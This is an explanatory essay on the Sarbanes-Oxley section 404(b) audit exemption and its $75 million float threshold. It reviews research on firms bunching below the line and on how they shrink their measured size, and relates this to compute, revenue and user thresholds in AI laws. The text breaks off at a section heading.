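# What the Sarbanes-Oxley Audit Exemption Shows About Compute, Revenue and User Thresholds in AI Rules

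## The audit exemption and why it bears on AI rules

A size threshold is a number that decides whether a rule applies to a firm, a product or a model. Lawmakers use thresholds to spare small firms costs they can barely afford and to keep regulators focused on large ones. But firms near a threshold may stay below it on purpose, and harm may be concentrated among the firms it exempts. Legislators in Europe and the United States have put size thresholds into AI laws. Some are based on the computing power used to build a model, others on the developer's revenue or the number of users. These laws are too new to have produced much evidence on whether either happens.

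Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires larger US public companies to pay an outside auditor each year for an opinion on their internal controls. Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors are exempt. Researchers have had about two decades of filings with which to count the companies just under this threshold and compare exempt companies' accounts with those of other companies. How far their findings can guide AI rules depends a good deal on what the exemption removes and how the law measures size.

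### What section 404 requires

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after a run of accounting scandals that ended in corrected accounts and bankruptcies. Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as rules on who may approve a payment, who counts the stock and who checks the books against the bank statement. Section 404(a) makes management responsible for these controls and requires each annual report to include management's assessment of whether they work. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine that assessment and report on it. The auditor's report is called the section 404(b) attestation.

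A hypothetical manufacturer with $120 million in yearly sales requires a clerk to match every invoice to a shipping record before the sale enters the books. The clerk leaves in September and nobody takes over the work. In the last week of December, a sales manager who is short of a bonus target enters $5 million of orders that won't ship until January. Because no one checks the invoices against the shipping records, the company reports the $5 million in the wrong year.

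The $5 million error is a misstatement, and a later public correction by the company would be a restatement. The unfilled clerk's job is a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a material error could go uncaught. It would have been one even if the sales manager had been honest. Under section 404(a), the managers ought to notice the gap and disclose it. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor would test the matching procedure, find no sign that anyone had carried it out since September, and report that. The ordinary yearly audit of the accounts is separate. An auditor who samples the December invoices may well catch the $5 million error, but that audit does not produce a published opinion on whether the control works.

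The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has proposed cutting back the attestation requirement. Its proposal acknowledges that an auditor's examination may reveal a material weakness that management had not identified or had not properly characterized (SEC, 2026).

A company below the threshold keeps its other duties. Its managers still assess and certify its controls, and an independent firm still audits its financial statements. Even the SEC's new proposal would keep those duties for all public companies, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). Research on the exemption therefore measures the value of having an outsider check controls that managers have already assessed. It cannot measure what happens when small companies face no rule at all, as firms below the threshold do in some other fields of law.

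### Public float and the filer classes

The law measures a company's size mainly by its public float, the market value of shares held by anyone other than insiders and large affiliated holders. A company calculates its float each year from the share price on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter.

Suppose the manufacturer has 10 million shares and a financial year that ends on December 31. Its founder and directors own 2 million of the shares, which do not count toward the float, so 8 million remain. The measuring day falls at the end of June. If the shares close at $9.30 that day, the float is 8 million × $9.30 = $74.4 million, and the company is under the threshold. If they close at $9.40, the float is $75.2 million, and the company is over it. The price in May or August does not affect the result.

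Small companies dislike this arrangement. According to the SEC, participants at its 2026 Small Business Forum discussed how a single measuring date affects a company's ability to plan for the cost of the attestation. The single date also helps a company that wants to stay under the threshold, because it knows months ahead which day's figure it has to keep down.

Float, together with revenue, sorts companies into three classes, which also have different deadlines for their annual reports:

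| Class | Public float | Annual report due after year-end | Section 404(b) attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filer | $700 million or more | 60 days | Yes |
| Accelerated filer | $75 million to under $700 million, with revenue of at least $100 million | 75 days | Yes, unless an emerging growth company |
| Non-accelerated filer | Under $75 million; or under $700 million with revenue below $100 million | 90 days | No |

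A company that has been filing reports for less than a year is also non-accelerated, whatever its float. In 2024, non-accelerated companies accounted for just over half of all registered companies but, by the SEC's estimate, about 1 percent of the market's total float. How much the exemption leaves out therefore depends on whether one counts companies or investors' money.

An accelerated filer regains its exemption on the float test only when its float drops below $60 million, a lower line than the one it crossed on the way up. The SEC raised this exit line from $50 million in its rule *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020). If the manufacturer reaches $76 million one June and slips to $70 million the next, it must keep paying for the attestation. A gap between the entry and exit lines stops companies from changing class with every swing in the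 share price. It also makes crossing the entry line more expensive, because the company may then pay for years, and this gives a company at $74 million another reason to stay below the line.

A company that crosses $75 million faces more than the attestation requirement. Its deadline for the annual report also shortens from 90 days to 75. Under rules that the SEC made in 2007 and loosened in 2018, it also lost the right to lighter disclosure, such as providing two years of audited accounts instead of three. Companies that clustered just below $75 million in that period could have been avoiding any of these requirements. The attestation was probably the main reason. Some commenters on a 2019 SEC proposal called it the most costly part of being an accelerated filer.

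### The line from 2002 to 2026

The $75 million figure came from a rule about filing deadlines. In 2002, less than two months after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC required companies with a public float of $75 million or more, which it called accelerated filers, to file their reports sooner. The SEC said it aimed to balance the market's need for information against the time companies need to prepare it. That is a different question from how large a company must be for an outside audit of its controls to be worth the fee.

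The rules the SEC wrote in 2003 to put section 404 into effect covered small companies too. But the SEC repeatedly postponed compliance for non-accelerated filers from 2003 through 2009, on the ground that they might have more difficulty preparing the reports. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis, then made the relief from attestation permanent. It added section 404(c), which exempts any company that is neither an accelerated nor a large accelerated filer. Companies that had stayed small all along thus went from postponement to exemption without ever having to get an auditor's attestation, so researchers cannot compare their accounts with and without a required auditor's opinion. Studies have to compare companies on either side of the threshold, or follow the ones that crossed it.

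Section 404(c) also required the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. In April 2011, the SEC's staff reported that audit fees had risen steeply when section 404 first took effect, but that compliance costs had fallen significantly after a new auditing standard and new guidance for managers. The staff recommended keeping the scope of the requirement unchanged.

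A year later, Congress added a second exemption in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. The act created the emerging growth company, a newly public company with revenue below a set limit, and exempted it from the attestation for up to five years after its first sale of shares to the public. A company loses the status sooner if its revenue reaches the limit, it issues more than $1 billion of nonconvertible debt within three years, or it becomes a large accelerated filer. The revenue limit started at $1 billion and rises with inflation. It is now $1.235 billion, according to the SEC's proposal *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). The $75 million line is not adjusted for inflation and has not changed since 2002.

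The SEC next changed the rule on March 12, 2020, when it exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a float under $700 million. *SEC changes accelerated filer definition* (2020), published that day on the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, reported that one commissioner, Allison Lee, dissented. The change meant that a biotechnology company with a float of $600 million and no product on the market no longer needed the attestation once its years as an emerging growth company ran out. The SEC reasoned that much of the attestation's cost does not shrink with the company, and that a business with little revenue has little cash of its own, so money for auditors may come out of investment and hiring.

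In 2020, the SEC chose not to exempt all smaller reporting companies from the attestation, which would have been simpler and broader than the exemption it adopted. Since 2018, that class has included every company with a float below $250 million. The SEC cited concern about the reliability of those companies' financial statements and about investors' ability to make informed decisions.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further than the step it had refused. The proposal would abolish the accelerated filer class, require the attestation only from large accelerated filers, and raise the float needed to become a large accelerated filer from $700 million to $2 billion. Companies could not enter that class until they had been reporting for five years, so even one that listed with a float of $10 billion would not need an attestation until then. About 81 percent of the domestic companies in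 the SEC's analysis would be exempt.

The SEC defended the $2 billion line by arguing that it would roughly restore the proportions of 2005, when the agency set the line at $700 million. Companies above the line then made up about 18 percent of all companies and nearly 95 percent of the market's float. Because share prices rose and the line did not change, it came to cover 35.4 percent of companies and 98.8 percent of float. A $2 billion line would cover 19.2 percent of companies and 93.5 percent of float. This argument is fair for the $700 million line but weaker for the attestation requirement, because the $700 million line determines who needs an auditor's opinion on controls only among companies that would otherwise be exempt. Those are emerging growth companies (since 2012) and companies with less than $100 million in revenue (since 2020). Established companies with more revenue are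 subject to a $75 million line, which the plan would in effect replace with one at $2 billion.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, made a related objection in a comment letter to the SEC. He supports a simpler system but opposes the plan in its current form. He argued that Congress designed emerging growth status to be temporary, with fixed exits, and that the plan would make the lighter regime the permanent default for any company that stays below the new threshold. He also questioned whether the SEC has the power to do this. Section 404(c) exempts companies outside the two accelerated classes but leaves the definition of those classes to the SEC, so the SEC can change which companies the statute exempts by changing its own definitions. If the plan becomes law, courts may have to decide whether Congress meant to give the SEC that much power.

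The SEC's plan was still a proposal on November 17, 2026, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026) in *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet*. Comments were due by July 20, and the SEC's regulatory agenda gives no date for final action, according to the law firm BCLP's *SEC 2026 regulatory agenda continues focus on easing disclosure requirements*. The thresholds of $75 million in float and $100 million in revenue therefore remain in force.

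### The same device in AI rules

Training compute, a measure specific to AI rules, is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In the common kind of language model, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) is used to process every token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers estimate the training compute of such a model as 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling the amount of text would double the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

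AI rules use compute, revenue and user counts the way securities law uses float. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier developers combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which can cover AI products that work as search engines or online platforms, bases its threshold on monthly users. In each case lawmakers care about something they cannot measure directly, such as how dangerous a model is or how many people a failure would hurt, so they use a number that roughly tracks it. The SEC likewise uses float as a proxy for how closely the market follows a company, but float is a poor guide to whether anyone is checking the company's invoices against its shipping records.

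### Gaming and coverage gaps

People who distrust size thresholds often conflate two complaints. The first is gaming, in which firms escape the rule by actually staying small or by changing what counts toward their measured size. The usual sign is bunching, which means that more firms sit just below the threshold than would be expected without it. The second is the coverage gap, which is the harm or risk from firms or models that the threshold leaves out for any reason.

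A company can game a threshold without creating a significant coverage gap. Suppose the manufacturer's shares stand at $9.50 in late June, for a float of $76 million, and a director buys 250,000 shares from outside investors. The float falls to $73.6 million and the company escapes the attestation. If someone has filled the clerk's job and the controls are sound, investors lose very little. Gaming can still do harm, for instance when a company turns down a good investment to avoid growing, but the harm is lost output, not inaccurate accounts. The AI equivalent would be a developer that ends a training run just below a compute threshold and releases a harmless model.

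A coverage gap can also arise without gaming. A company with a float of $20 million is far below the threshold and has no reason to think about it. Its accounts may still be badly wrong, and no outside auditor will have given an opinion on the controls that let the error through. Likewise, a small developer might train a model on a tenth of the compute specified in the law, only because of its budget, and find that the model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack.

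A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 1,000 companies are exempt, 50 of them only because they managed their size. If one in ten of the other 950 misstates its accounts, and the 50 are twice as likely to, there are 95 misstatements among the 950 and 10 among the 50. A regulator who ended all gaming would bring 50 more companies under the attestation requirement and prevent at most 10 of the 105 misstatements. Other numbers would change these proportions, especially if the companies that work hardest to avoid outside review are the ones with something to hide. Bunching alone can't show whether they are, because a count of companies below $75 million doesn't measure the quality of their books.

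A high rate of misstatement among exempt companies does not prove that the exemption is to blame. A company with one bookkeeper may make more mistakes than a company with forty, whether or not an auditor attests to its controls. The exemption causes only the errors that an attestation would have prevented, and to estimate those, a researcher needs to compare exempt companies with similar companies that did get one.

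A single change in the law can also affect gaming and coverage differently. The SEC's 2026 plan would replace the one measuring day with an average share price over ten trading days, which would make a brief dip in the price less useful to a company near the line. But it would also require a company to be above $2 billion for two years running before it enters the top class, so a company that got its float under the line every other year could stay out indefinitely. The plan's effect on gaming is therefore mixed, but it would clearly reduce coverage, because every company between the old lines and the new one would lose the compulsory outside check, including the great majority that have never tried to manage their size.

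## Bunching below the $75 million line

To find bunching, a researcher has to estimate how many companies would be just below $75 million without the line, then compare that estimate with the actual count. The count alone isn't evidence of gaming because small public companies outnumber large ones, so there would be slightly more companies at $74 million than at $76 million even if Congress had never passed Sarbanes-Oxley.

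*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala 2023) made that estimate for 1993 to 2015. Most financial databases leave out public float, so Dharmapala used a program to read it off the first page of each annual report. The program collected about 161,000 figures from nearly 24,000 companies and other filers. Each figure covers one company in one year (a firm-year), so a company that stays just under the line for five years counts five times.

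### How the method works

The first step is to sort the firm-years by float into $1 million bins, from $50 million to $150 million. One bin runs from $74 million up to, but not including, $75 million, so no bin straddles the line. The number of firm-years per bin generally falls as float rises.

Next, Dharmapala leaves out the bins between $66 million and $83 million, where companies may be reacting to the line, and fits a smooth curve to the counts in the remaining bins. The curve is a fifth-order polynomial, a formula built from float and its powers up to the fifth. It can bend gently several times but cannot jump at a single point. The curve gives a predicted count for each omitted bin, which Dharmapala then subtracts from the actual count. If companies are holding themselves under the line, the actual counts will be higher than predicted just below $75 million and lower than predicted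 just above it.

Some companies near the line have no reason to stay below it. An accelerated filer whose float has slipped to $74 million still needs the attestation, since the exit line was $50 million for most of the years studied. Dharmapala therefore removed 1,508 firm-years in which a company had been under the line the year before but had crossed it earlier. That left 10,093 firm-years for 2003 to 2015, which is still a small number for this method. There would be far fewer observations for AI developers.

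The prediction depends on two assumptions. One is that the line does not affect companies far from it, because the curve is estimated from them. This would fail if companies began to limit their growth long before they reached $75 million. If a company that would have grown from $60 million to $66 million stays at $60 million instead, it raises the count there, which pushes the curve up and makes the surplus near the line look smaller than it is. Dharmapala checked for this by measuring how fast floats grew among companies between $50 million and $65 million. The median growth rate was higher after 2002 than before, which gives no sign that companies were holding back, although rising share prices could have hidden some of it.

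The other assumption is that without the line, the counts would fall smoothly through $75 million. It fails if anything else makes $75 million special. Until 2007, for example, a company needed a float above $75 million to use a simplified form for selling new shares. This gave some companies a reason to be above the line and may have hidden part of the bunching below it. Dharmapala expects the effect to be small because such share sales are uncommon. The years before 2003 provide a more general check, since a natural cluster at $75 million should have appeared then too.

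### What the counts show

For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicts 1,121 firm-years between $66 million and $75 million, but the filings contain 1,272. The excess of 151 is about 13.5 percent of the predicted number. Dharmapala divides the excess by the actual number instead and gets about 12 percent, which is the share of companies in that range that were there because of the line.

The same excess can be used to estimate how far companies would lower their float to stay below the line. The nine bins have an average predicted count of 124.6 companies (1,121 ÷ 9), so the 151 extra companies would fill about 1.2 bins, or $1.2 million. If they all came from just above the line, and every company there moved, they would empty the range from $75 million to $76.2 million. Companies would then be willing to cut their float by at most about $1.2 million. The manufacturer whose director bought shares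 to bring its float down from $76 million would be close to that limit.

| Years | Firm-years in sample | Excess below the line | Largest implied cut in float, $ million (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | 10,247 | −28 | −0.2 (0.4) |
| 2003–2015 | 10,093 | 151 | 1.2 (0.5) |
| 2003–2009 | 7,298 | 146 | 1.6 (0.6) |
| 2010–2015 | 2,795 | 5 | 0.15 (0.6) |

Before the line existed there was no bunching at $75 million, since the small negative number is well within the range of chance. Dharmapala also found none at $57 million, roughly the equivalent of $75 million in the earlier period's prices. Bunching appeared in 2003, and almost all of it falls in the seven years to 2009, when about 21 more companies a year sat just below the line than the curve predicts. Averaged over the whole period to 2015, the figure is about 12 a year, so some companies were clearly keeping themselves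 below the threshold, but not many.

If 151 firm-years moved from above the line to below it, about 151 should be missing above it, but the shortfall is only 56. Companies that left the stock market to avoid the rule would make the shortfall larger, so they can't account for the difference. Dharmapala calls the mismatch difficult to explain. A second calculation, which takes the shape of the curve from the years before 2003, gives an excess below the line and a shortfall above it of 107 each. Dharmapala scaled the earlier counts until the two matched, so their agreement is not evidence of anything. But the second calculation does suggest that the baseline figure of 151 is not too low.

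The decline after 2009 is less certain than the table suggests. The estimate for 2010 to 2015 rests on far fewer firm-years near the line. With a standard error of 0.6, it is compatible with cuts of up to about $1.4 million, nearly as large as in the earlier years. Dharmapala also looked at machine-readable SEC data for 2009 to 2020, and a chart of the floats in that data shows little sign of bunching. The evidence favours a real decline but does not prove that bunching had stopped.

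A decline in bunching could have several causes, and only some involve cheaper audits. Auditors and companies may have learned to do the work for less, and a new auditing standard in 2007 was meant to help them. But before 2007, a company that crossed the line also had to begin management's own assessment under section 404(a). From that year the assessment applied to everyone, so crossing brought fewer new duties. The exemption was also temporary until 2010, and a company that did not know how demanding the rules would become had good reason to wait before crossing. From 2012, emerging growth companies had their own exemption, which gave them much less reason to stay just below $75 million.

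### From a count to a cost

Seven years earlier, Dharmapala (2016) drew a stronger conclusion from the same filings. That draft, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, called the bunching "substantial" and calculated what the attestation costs a company. It reported 257 excess firm-years against 1,334 predicted, a surplus of 19 percent, and an implied cut in float of $1.7 million. Dharmapala also thought then that bunching was still visible in 2010 to 2015 and was not disappearing.

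The surplus shrank mainly because the draft's baseline includes companies that had already crossed the line, while the later version's baseline excludes most of them. Excluding them removed 319 firm-years from the range between $66 million and $75 million but lowered the predicted number there by only 213. In the draft, Dharmapala also tried identifying these companies by a different method, which removed 2,736 firm-years and raised the implied cut to $2.3 million. Bunching appears in every version, but its size depends on which companies a researcher believes no longer had a reason to stay below the line.

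The draft also contains evidence that does not depend on a fitted curve. Dharmapala followed companies that reported a float between $66 million and $75 million. Before 2003, 61 percent of them crossed the $75 million line within five years, compared with 52 percent afterwards. One would expect this drop if companies were trying to stay under the line, although other changes in the stock market could account for some of it.

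Dharmapala estimated the cost of complying by considering a company for which shrinking and complying are equally bad. By the draft's estimate, that company's float would be $76.7 million, or $1.7 million above the line. Outside investors hold about 60 percent of the shares in companies of this size, so if it complies, its total market value should be $76.7 million ÷ 0.6, or about $128 million. Dharmapala then used smaller companies, which the rule exempts, to estimate what a company with this float would be worth without the rule, and got $132 million or $134 million, depending on the statistical model. The differences, about $4 million and $6 million, are the draft's estimates of the net cost of the attestation over the years a company might have expected to avoid it. Dharmapala's earlier summary of the work, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, gave about $6 million.

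This calculation is fragile because it subtracts one large estimate from another to get a small number. If outside investors held 58 percent of the shares instead of 60, the company's value under the rule would be $132 million and the lower estimate of the cost would fall to zero. The draft reports an average of 63 percent for companies just above the line, which would put the cost at $10 million to $12 million.

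The 2023 version drops the estimate. Dharmapala had already explained the underlying problem in the draft, and now chose to stop adding assumptions. A company will shrink as long as shrinking costs it less than complying. Bunching shows how much companies shrink, but working out the compliance cost also requires knowing what that shrinking costs them, which companies don't report.

Suppose no company will cut its float by more than $1.2 million to avoid the attestation. If a cut of that size costs about $30,000, in fees and in the extra risk a director takes on by buying more shares, then complying must also cost about $30,000 for a company at that limit. If the same cut means giving up a share sale and losing $2 million in profit, complying must cost about $2 million. The number of companies just under the line could be the same in both cases.

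### A study that does put a price on it

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) estimated what the rules cost companies in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, using an assumption about how companies shrink. They collected the floats of US listed companies from 1994 to 2018 and found bunching below three lines: $25 million, below which companies could disclose less until 2008; $75 million; and $700 million, where a newly public company loses its emerging growth status. For each line, they compared the years when the rule applied with the years when it did not. They ran the same comparison at $15 million, $60 million and $500 million, where no rule changes, and found no bunching.

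Because share prices move, a company that aims for a float of $74 million may end up at $70 million or $77 million. Ewens and colleagues therefore measure how the whole distribution changes around the line. For every level of float, they work out the share of companies below it with and without the rule. When companies hold down their float to stay under the line, more of them lie below any given level near it, which opens a gap between the curves with and without the rule. The area of the gap grows with the number of companies that hold back and with how far each one moves. Ewens and colleagues also estimate how many companies do not react.

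They then assume that a company which cuts its shareholders' equity fills the hole with debt. Too much debt is costly, and an earlier study by van Binsbergen, Graham and Yang had estimated how costly. Written for the $75 million line, the formula for the yearly cost *k*, in millions of dollars, is:

*k* = ½ × β × η × *q* × *z* × *r*² × (1 − 75/*z*)²

Here *z* is the float the company would have had without the rule. Ewens and colleagues estimate that *z* is $94.5 million for the last company willing to shrink. The other inputs are the interest rate on the company's debt (*r* = 0.093), the ratio of float to the book value of assets (η = 0.88), the ratio of market value to book value (*q* = 1.68), and how steeply the cost of debt rises as a company borrows more (β = 4.73). With these values, the formula gives $122,000 a year. Since this company is indifferent between shrinking and complying,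 complying must cost it the same amount.

| Line | Years with the rule | What companies avoid | Float of the last company to shrink | Companies that do not react | Yearly net cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27.0 million | 48% | $26,000 |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | Section 404 and earlier deadlines | $94.5 million | 78% | $122,000 |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Loss of emerging growth status | $838 million | 53% | $713,000 |

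The largest cut at the $75 million line is therefore $19.5 million, twelve times Dharmapala's $1.6 million for 2003 to 2009. Yet the estimated cost is only $122,000 a year, which, if it continued forever, would be worth about $1.7 million today at the 7 percent discount rate that Ewens and colleagues use. The 2016 draft put the cost at $4 million to $6 million, based on a cut of only $1.7 million. An estimated cut more than eleven times as large thus came with less than half the cost, which shows that the cost estimates depend much more on the assumed price of shrinking than on the bunching itself.

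Dharmapala normally predicts the counts by fitting a curve to the years with the rule, while Ewens and colleagues normally use the years without it. Each also tried the other's approach and got an answer broadly similar to their original one, so the choice of method does not explain why the two studies differ. With a fitted curve, the last company to shrink has a float of $92.7 million and the cost is $102,000.

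The two studies count different companies. Ewens and colleagues include only companies that were below the line the year before, most of which still had an exemption to lose. Dharmapala also includes companies that were above $75 million the year before, which don't escape the audit requirement by falling just below that line.

The two estimates also differ in how they treat companies that do not react. Dharmapala's $1.6 million applies if every company just above the line moves below it. If only 22 percent of companies react, as Ewens and colleagues estimate, the same surplus has to come from a range about $7.3 million wide ($1.6 million ÷ 0.22). That explains part of the gap between $1.6 million and $19.5 million. Most of the rest probably comes from measuring the whole distribution instead of counting companies between $66 million and $75 million, since the area between the curves gives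 extra weight to companies that move a long way.

The studies also give different results for the later years. When Ewens and colleagues ran their estimate for 2008 to 2018, the last company to shrink had a float of $97.4 million and the estimated cost rose to $156,000. Dharmapala's estimate for 2010 to 2015 was near zero, but the two results are not strictly comparable. The longer period includes 2008 and 2009, when Dharmapala's data may still contain bunching. From 2008, companies under $75 million could also use the lighter disclosure rules that had previously stopped at $25 million, so they had more to lose by crossing the line. Ewens and colleagues valued those rules at about $44,000 a year for a company near the line, which is more than the whole increase in the estimated cost. Neither study settles whether companies were still avoiding the attestation itself after 2010.

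Dharmapala objects mainly to the conversion into dollars, which requires the strong assumptions that companies manage their float entirely through debt and that one particular formula captures what the debt costs them. Ewens and colleagues have some evidence for the first assumption. Once the rule applied, companies just below $75 million carried more debt relative to those just above, while the share of stock held by insiders showed no clear change. Replacing the formula with one from another study barely changed the result, but that formula also measures the cost of debt, so the check doesn't test whether debt was the right thing to measure. Other researchers have found companies using different methods, including some that change only what they count as float. If those methods are cheaper than borrowing, the $122,000 estimate is too high. It is too low if shrinking has costs that the formula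 omits, such as suspicion from investors who notice that a company is avoiding an audit.

### Does little bunching mean a light burden?

In the 2023 version, Dharmapala no longer estimates the cost but still argues that such modest bunching casts some doubt on claims that the rules are a heavy burden. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on several premises, some less secure than others.

Counting companies just below the line measures avoidance only if the companies that avoid the rule end up there. Most of them probably do, if the counted range is wide enough. In the 2016 draft, Dharmapala found one cluster right under $75 million and a larger one between $69 million and $71 million. The second cluster may consist of companies that wanted a margin of safety, since a company at $70 million would stay under the line even if its share price rose 7 percent on the measuring day. But a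 company can also avoid the rule by selling itself to a private buyer or never listing its shares, and then it is not in the data. Using figures from work by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, Dharmapala calculates that about 12 more small public companies a year were sold to private buyers in the two years after Sarbanes-Oxley, which is as many as the average number bunching below the line.

The evidence suggests that this rule kept few companies from going public. Ewens and colleagues studied about 21,000 companies with venture capital backing and found that higher regulatory costs made them less likely to go public. But removing the Sarbanes-Oxley costs from their model raised the yearly chance of a listing only from 0.95 to 0.96 percent. Most of these companies would have been under $75 million when they listed, and therefore exempt. Ewens and colleagues also found no sign that regulatory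 costs led companies to go private.

The weakest premise is that companies can stay below the line cheaply. If doing so is expensive, they may cross it and pay for the attestation even though they find it very costly. Dharmapala replies that other studies have found companies managing their float, and that the bunching of 2003 to 2009 itself proves the cost of staying below the line is not prohibitive. This is true of the companies that bunched. A founder with spare cash can easily buy out some of the other shareholders, but a company that needs to sell shares to pay for a new factory may accept a large compliance bill because giving up the factory would be worse. The estimate that 78 percent of companies near the line do not react fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if those companies consider the attestation a minor expense.

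A company's decision whether to shrink gives only a lower or upper limit on its cost of complying. If it shrinks to stay below the line, complying would have cost at least as much as shrinking did, and if it could have shrunk but didn't, complying costs no more than shrinking would have. Neither limit can be put in dollars without an estimate of the cost of shrinking. Changes in bunching over time are somewhat more informative. If shrinking was as expensive in 2012 as in 2004, a fall in bunching between those years means that companies had become less eager to avoid the duties above the line. That would be good evidence of a falling burden if those duties and the companies near the line had stayed the same, but both changed.

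Bunching can be evidence only about the net cost of the attestation to the company. A company weighs the cost against the benefits, such as investors who trust its accounts more and charge it less for capital, so one with a large audit bill might still not bunch. Bunching also leaves out whatever the rule is worth to anyone else. Managers who take personal benefits from a company might keep it small to avoid an auditor's attention, in which case bunching would overstate the cost to shareholders. Dharmapala tested this in the draft by dropping companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders, and the implied cut stayed at about $1.7 million, but governance data were available for few companies this small.

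Finally, companies near $75 million would have to be representative of the rest. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on smaller companies. Using figures that companies gave the SEC, Ewens and colleagues estimate that complying costs only about 37 percent more for a company with twice the float. At that rate, the $122,000 cost for a company with a float of $94.5 million would fall to about $60,000 for one at $20 million, which is more than twice as large a share of its float. A company that small is too far below the line to be counted in the bunching. The attestation could therefore be a heavy burden for most of the companies that the exemption covers, even if it is a light one at $75 million.

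## How firms keep their measured size down

A count of companies just below $75 million shows that some keep their float down, but not how they do it. Two companies may both report a float of $74 million, one because it cancelled a new plant and the other because it reclassified a shareholder as an affiliate, which does not reduce investment.

### Three kinds of size management

In real shrinkage, a firm lowers its measured size by doing less business than it otherwise would. For example, it might turn down an order, leave a post unfilled or put off building a warehouse.

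A firm can lower its measured size without changing its business by altering what is counted. Managers may reclassify an item, or arrange for the figure to be low on the measuring day and recover soon after.

A firm can also keep its measured size down by changing who owns it, how it is financed or how many legal entities it consists of, while carrying on the same activity. For example, it can borrow instead of selling shares, pay out spare cash or split into two companies. Similarly, an AI developer near a compute threshold could leave preliminary runs out of the total or divide the work between two companies.

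Real shrinkage is usually the most wasteful, because customers and workers lose something that was worth producing. Changing what is counted uses almost no resources, but it can still do harm. An investor who sells in June, after managers have rushed out bad news, gets too little for the shares, and a company that lawmakers meant to cover escapes the rule without getting any smaller. A change in form or financing tends to fall in between, because the firm pays fees, keeps a second set of books, or borrows more and so runs a greater risk of bankruptcy.

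Real shrinkage is the hardest for regulators to detect, because the reported figure is true and a warehouse the firm never built leaves no record. A loan or a split leaves documents, but firms borrow and split for many ordinary reasons. Relabelling is the easiest to prove, provided someone compares the reported figure with the underlying records.

### Less investment and more cash paid out

While the SEC kept postponing section 404 for non-accelerated filers, those companies had a reason to stay in that class. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that these companies invested less, paid out more cash and released more bad news than comparable companies. The 2008 working-paper version covered 806 non-accelerated filers and 485 accelerated filers between June 2003 and December 2005, none with a market value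 above $150 million.

The accelerated filers are a useful comparison group because falling below $75 million would not have helped them. For nearly all of that period, a company could leave their class only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years in a row. Gao and colleagues also sorted companies from 1999–2001, before the threshold existed, into the classes they would have belonged to, and measured how much the gap between the classes had changed since then.

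| What companies did | Companies | Compared with | Change in the gap | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed below $75 million the next year | Non-accelerated filers | Accelerated filers | +8.5 points | 77% |
| Changed their yearly investment | Non-accelerated filers with a float of $45 million or more | Smaller non-accelerated filers | −3.3% of assets | −0.1% of assets |
| Made an acquisition | Non-accelerated filers with a float under $45 million | Accelerated filers | −2.2 points | 9.8% |
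| Paid cash to shareholders | Non-accelerated filers with a float of $45 million or more | Smaller non-accelerated filers | +3.2 points | 9.8% |
| Changed the number of shares outsiders hold | Non-accelerated filers with a float of $45 million or more | Smaller non-accelerated filers | About −4% | – |

For a company with $60 million in assets, the investment result would mean spending about $2 million less in a year. Companies closer to the threshold cut back more, as expected if they were trying to stay under it. The acquisition result is weaker, because it is only marginally significant and did not grow stronger near the threshold. Gao and colleagues had also expected fewer share offerings, but found no reliable difference after controlling for other company characteristics. They suspect that their database missed many small offerings.

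The obvious rival explanation is that the federal government cut the top tax rate on dividends from 38.1 percent to 15 percent in May 2003, and many companies raised their payouts. Gao and colleagues reply that the cut applied to shareholders in both classes of company, so it should not have changed the gap between the classes.

The comparison group has its own problem, though, because accelerated filers began to comply with section 404 in late 2004 and had less money left for shareholders after paying their auditors. That alone might make non-accelerated filers' payouts look large by comparison. It cannot explain why non-accelerated filers with a float above $45 million raised their payouts more than smaller ones did, since neither group was paying for an attestation. It also cannot explain the investment result, which comes from the same comparison.

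When companies actually shrink to stay below the line, it is also harder to study how section 404 affected the companies above it. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (2018), a study summarized on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sorts companies by their float in 2002 and compares those just above $75 million with those just below. Sorting by an early date keeps companies from choosing their group. But companies below the line had to stay there through 2004 to avoid the rule, and some may have done so by investing less. Albuquerque and Zhu (2013) compared small companies on both sides and found that investment fell by similar amounts, in a decline that had begun before the law. The simplest reading is that section 404 had little effect on investment, but the same pattern would appear if companies above the line cut investment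 to pay for compliance while those below cut it to avoid compliance.

### Lowering the share price for one quarter

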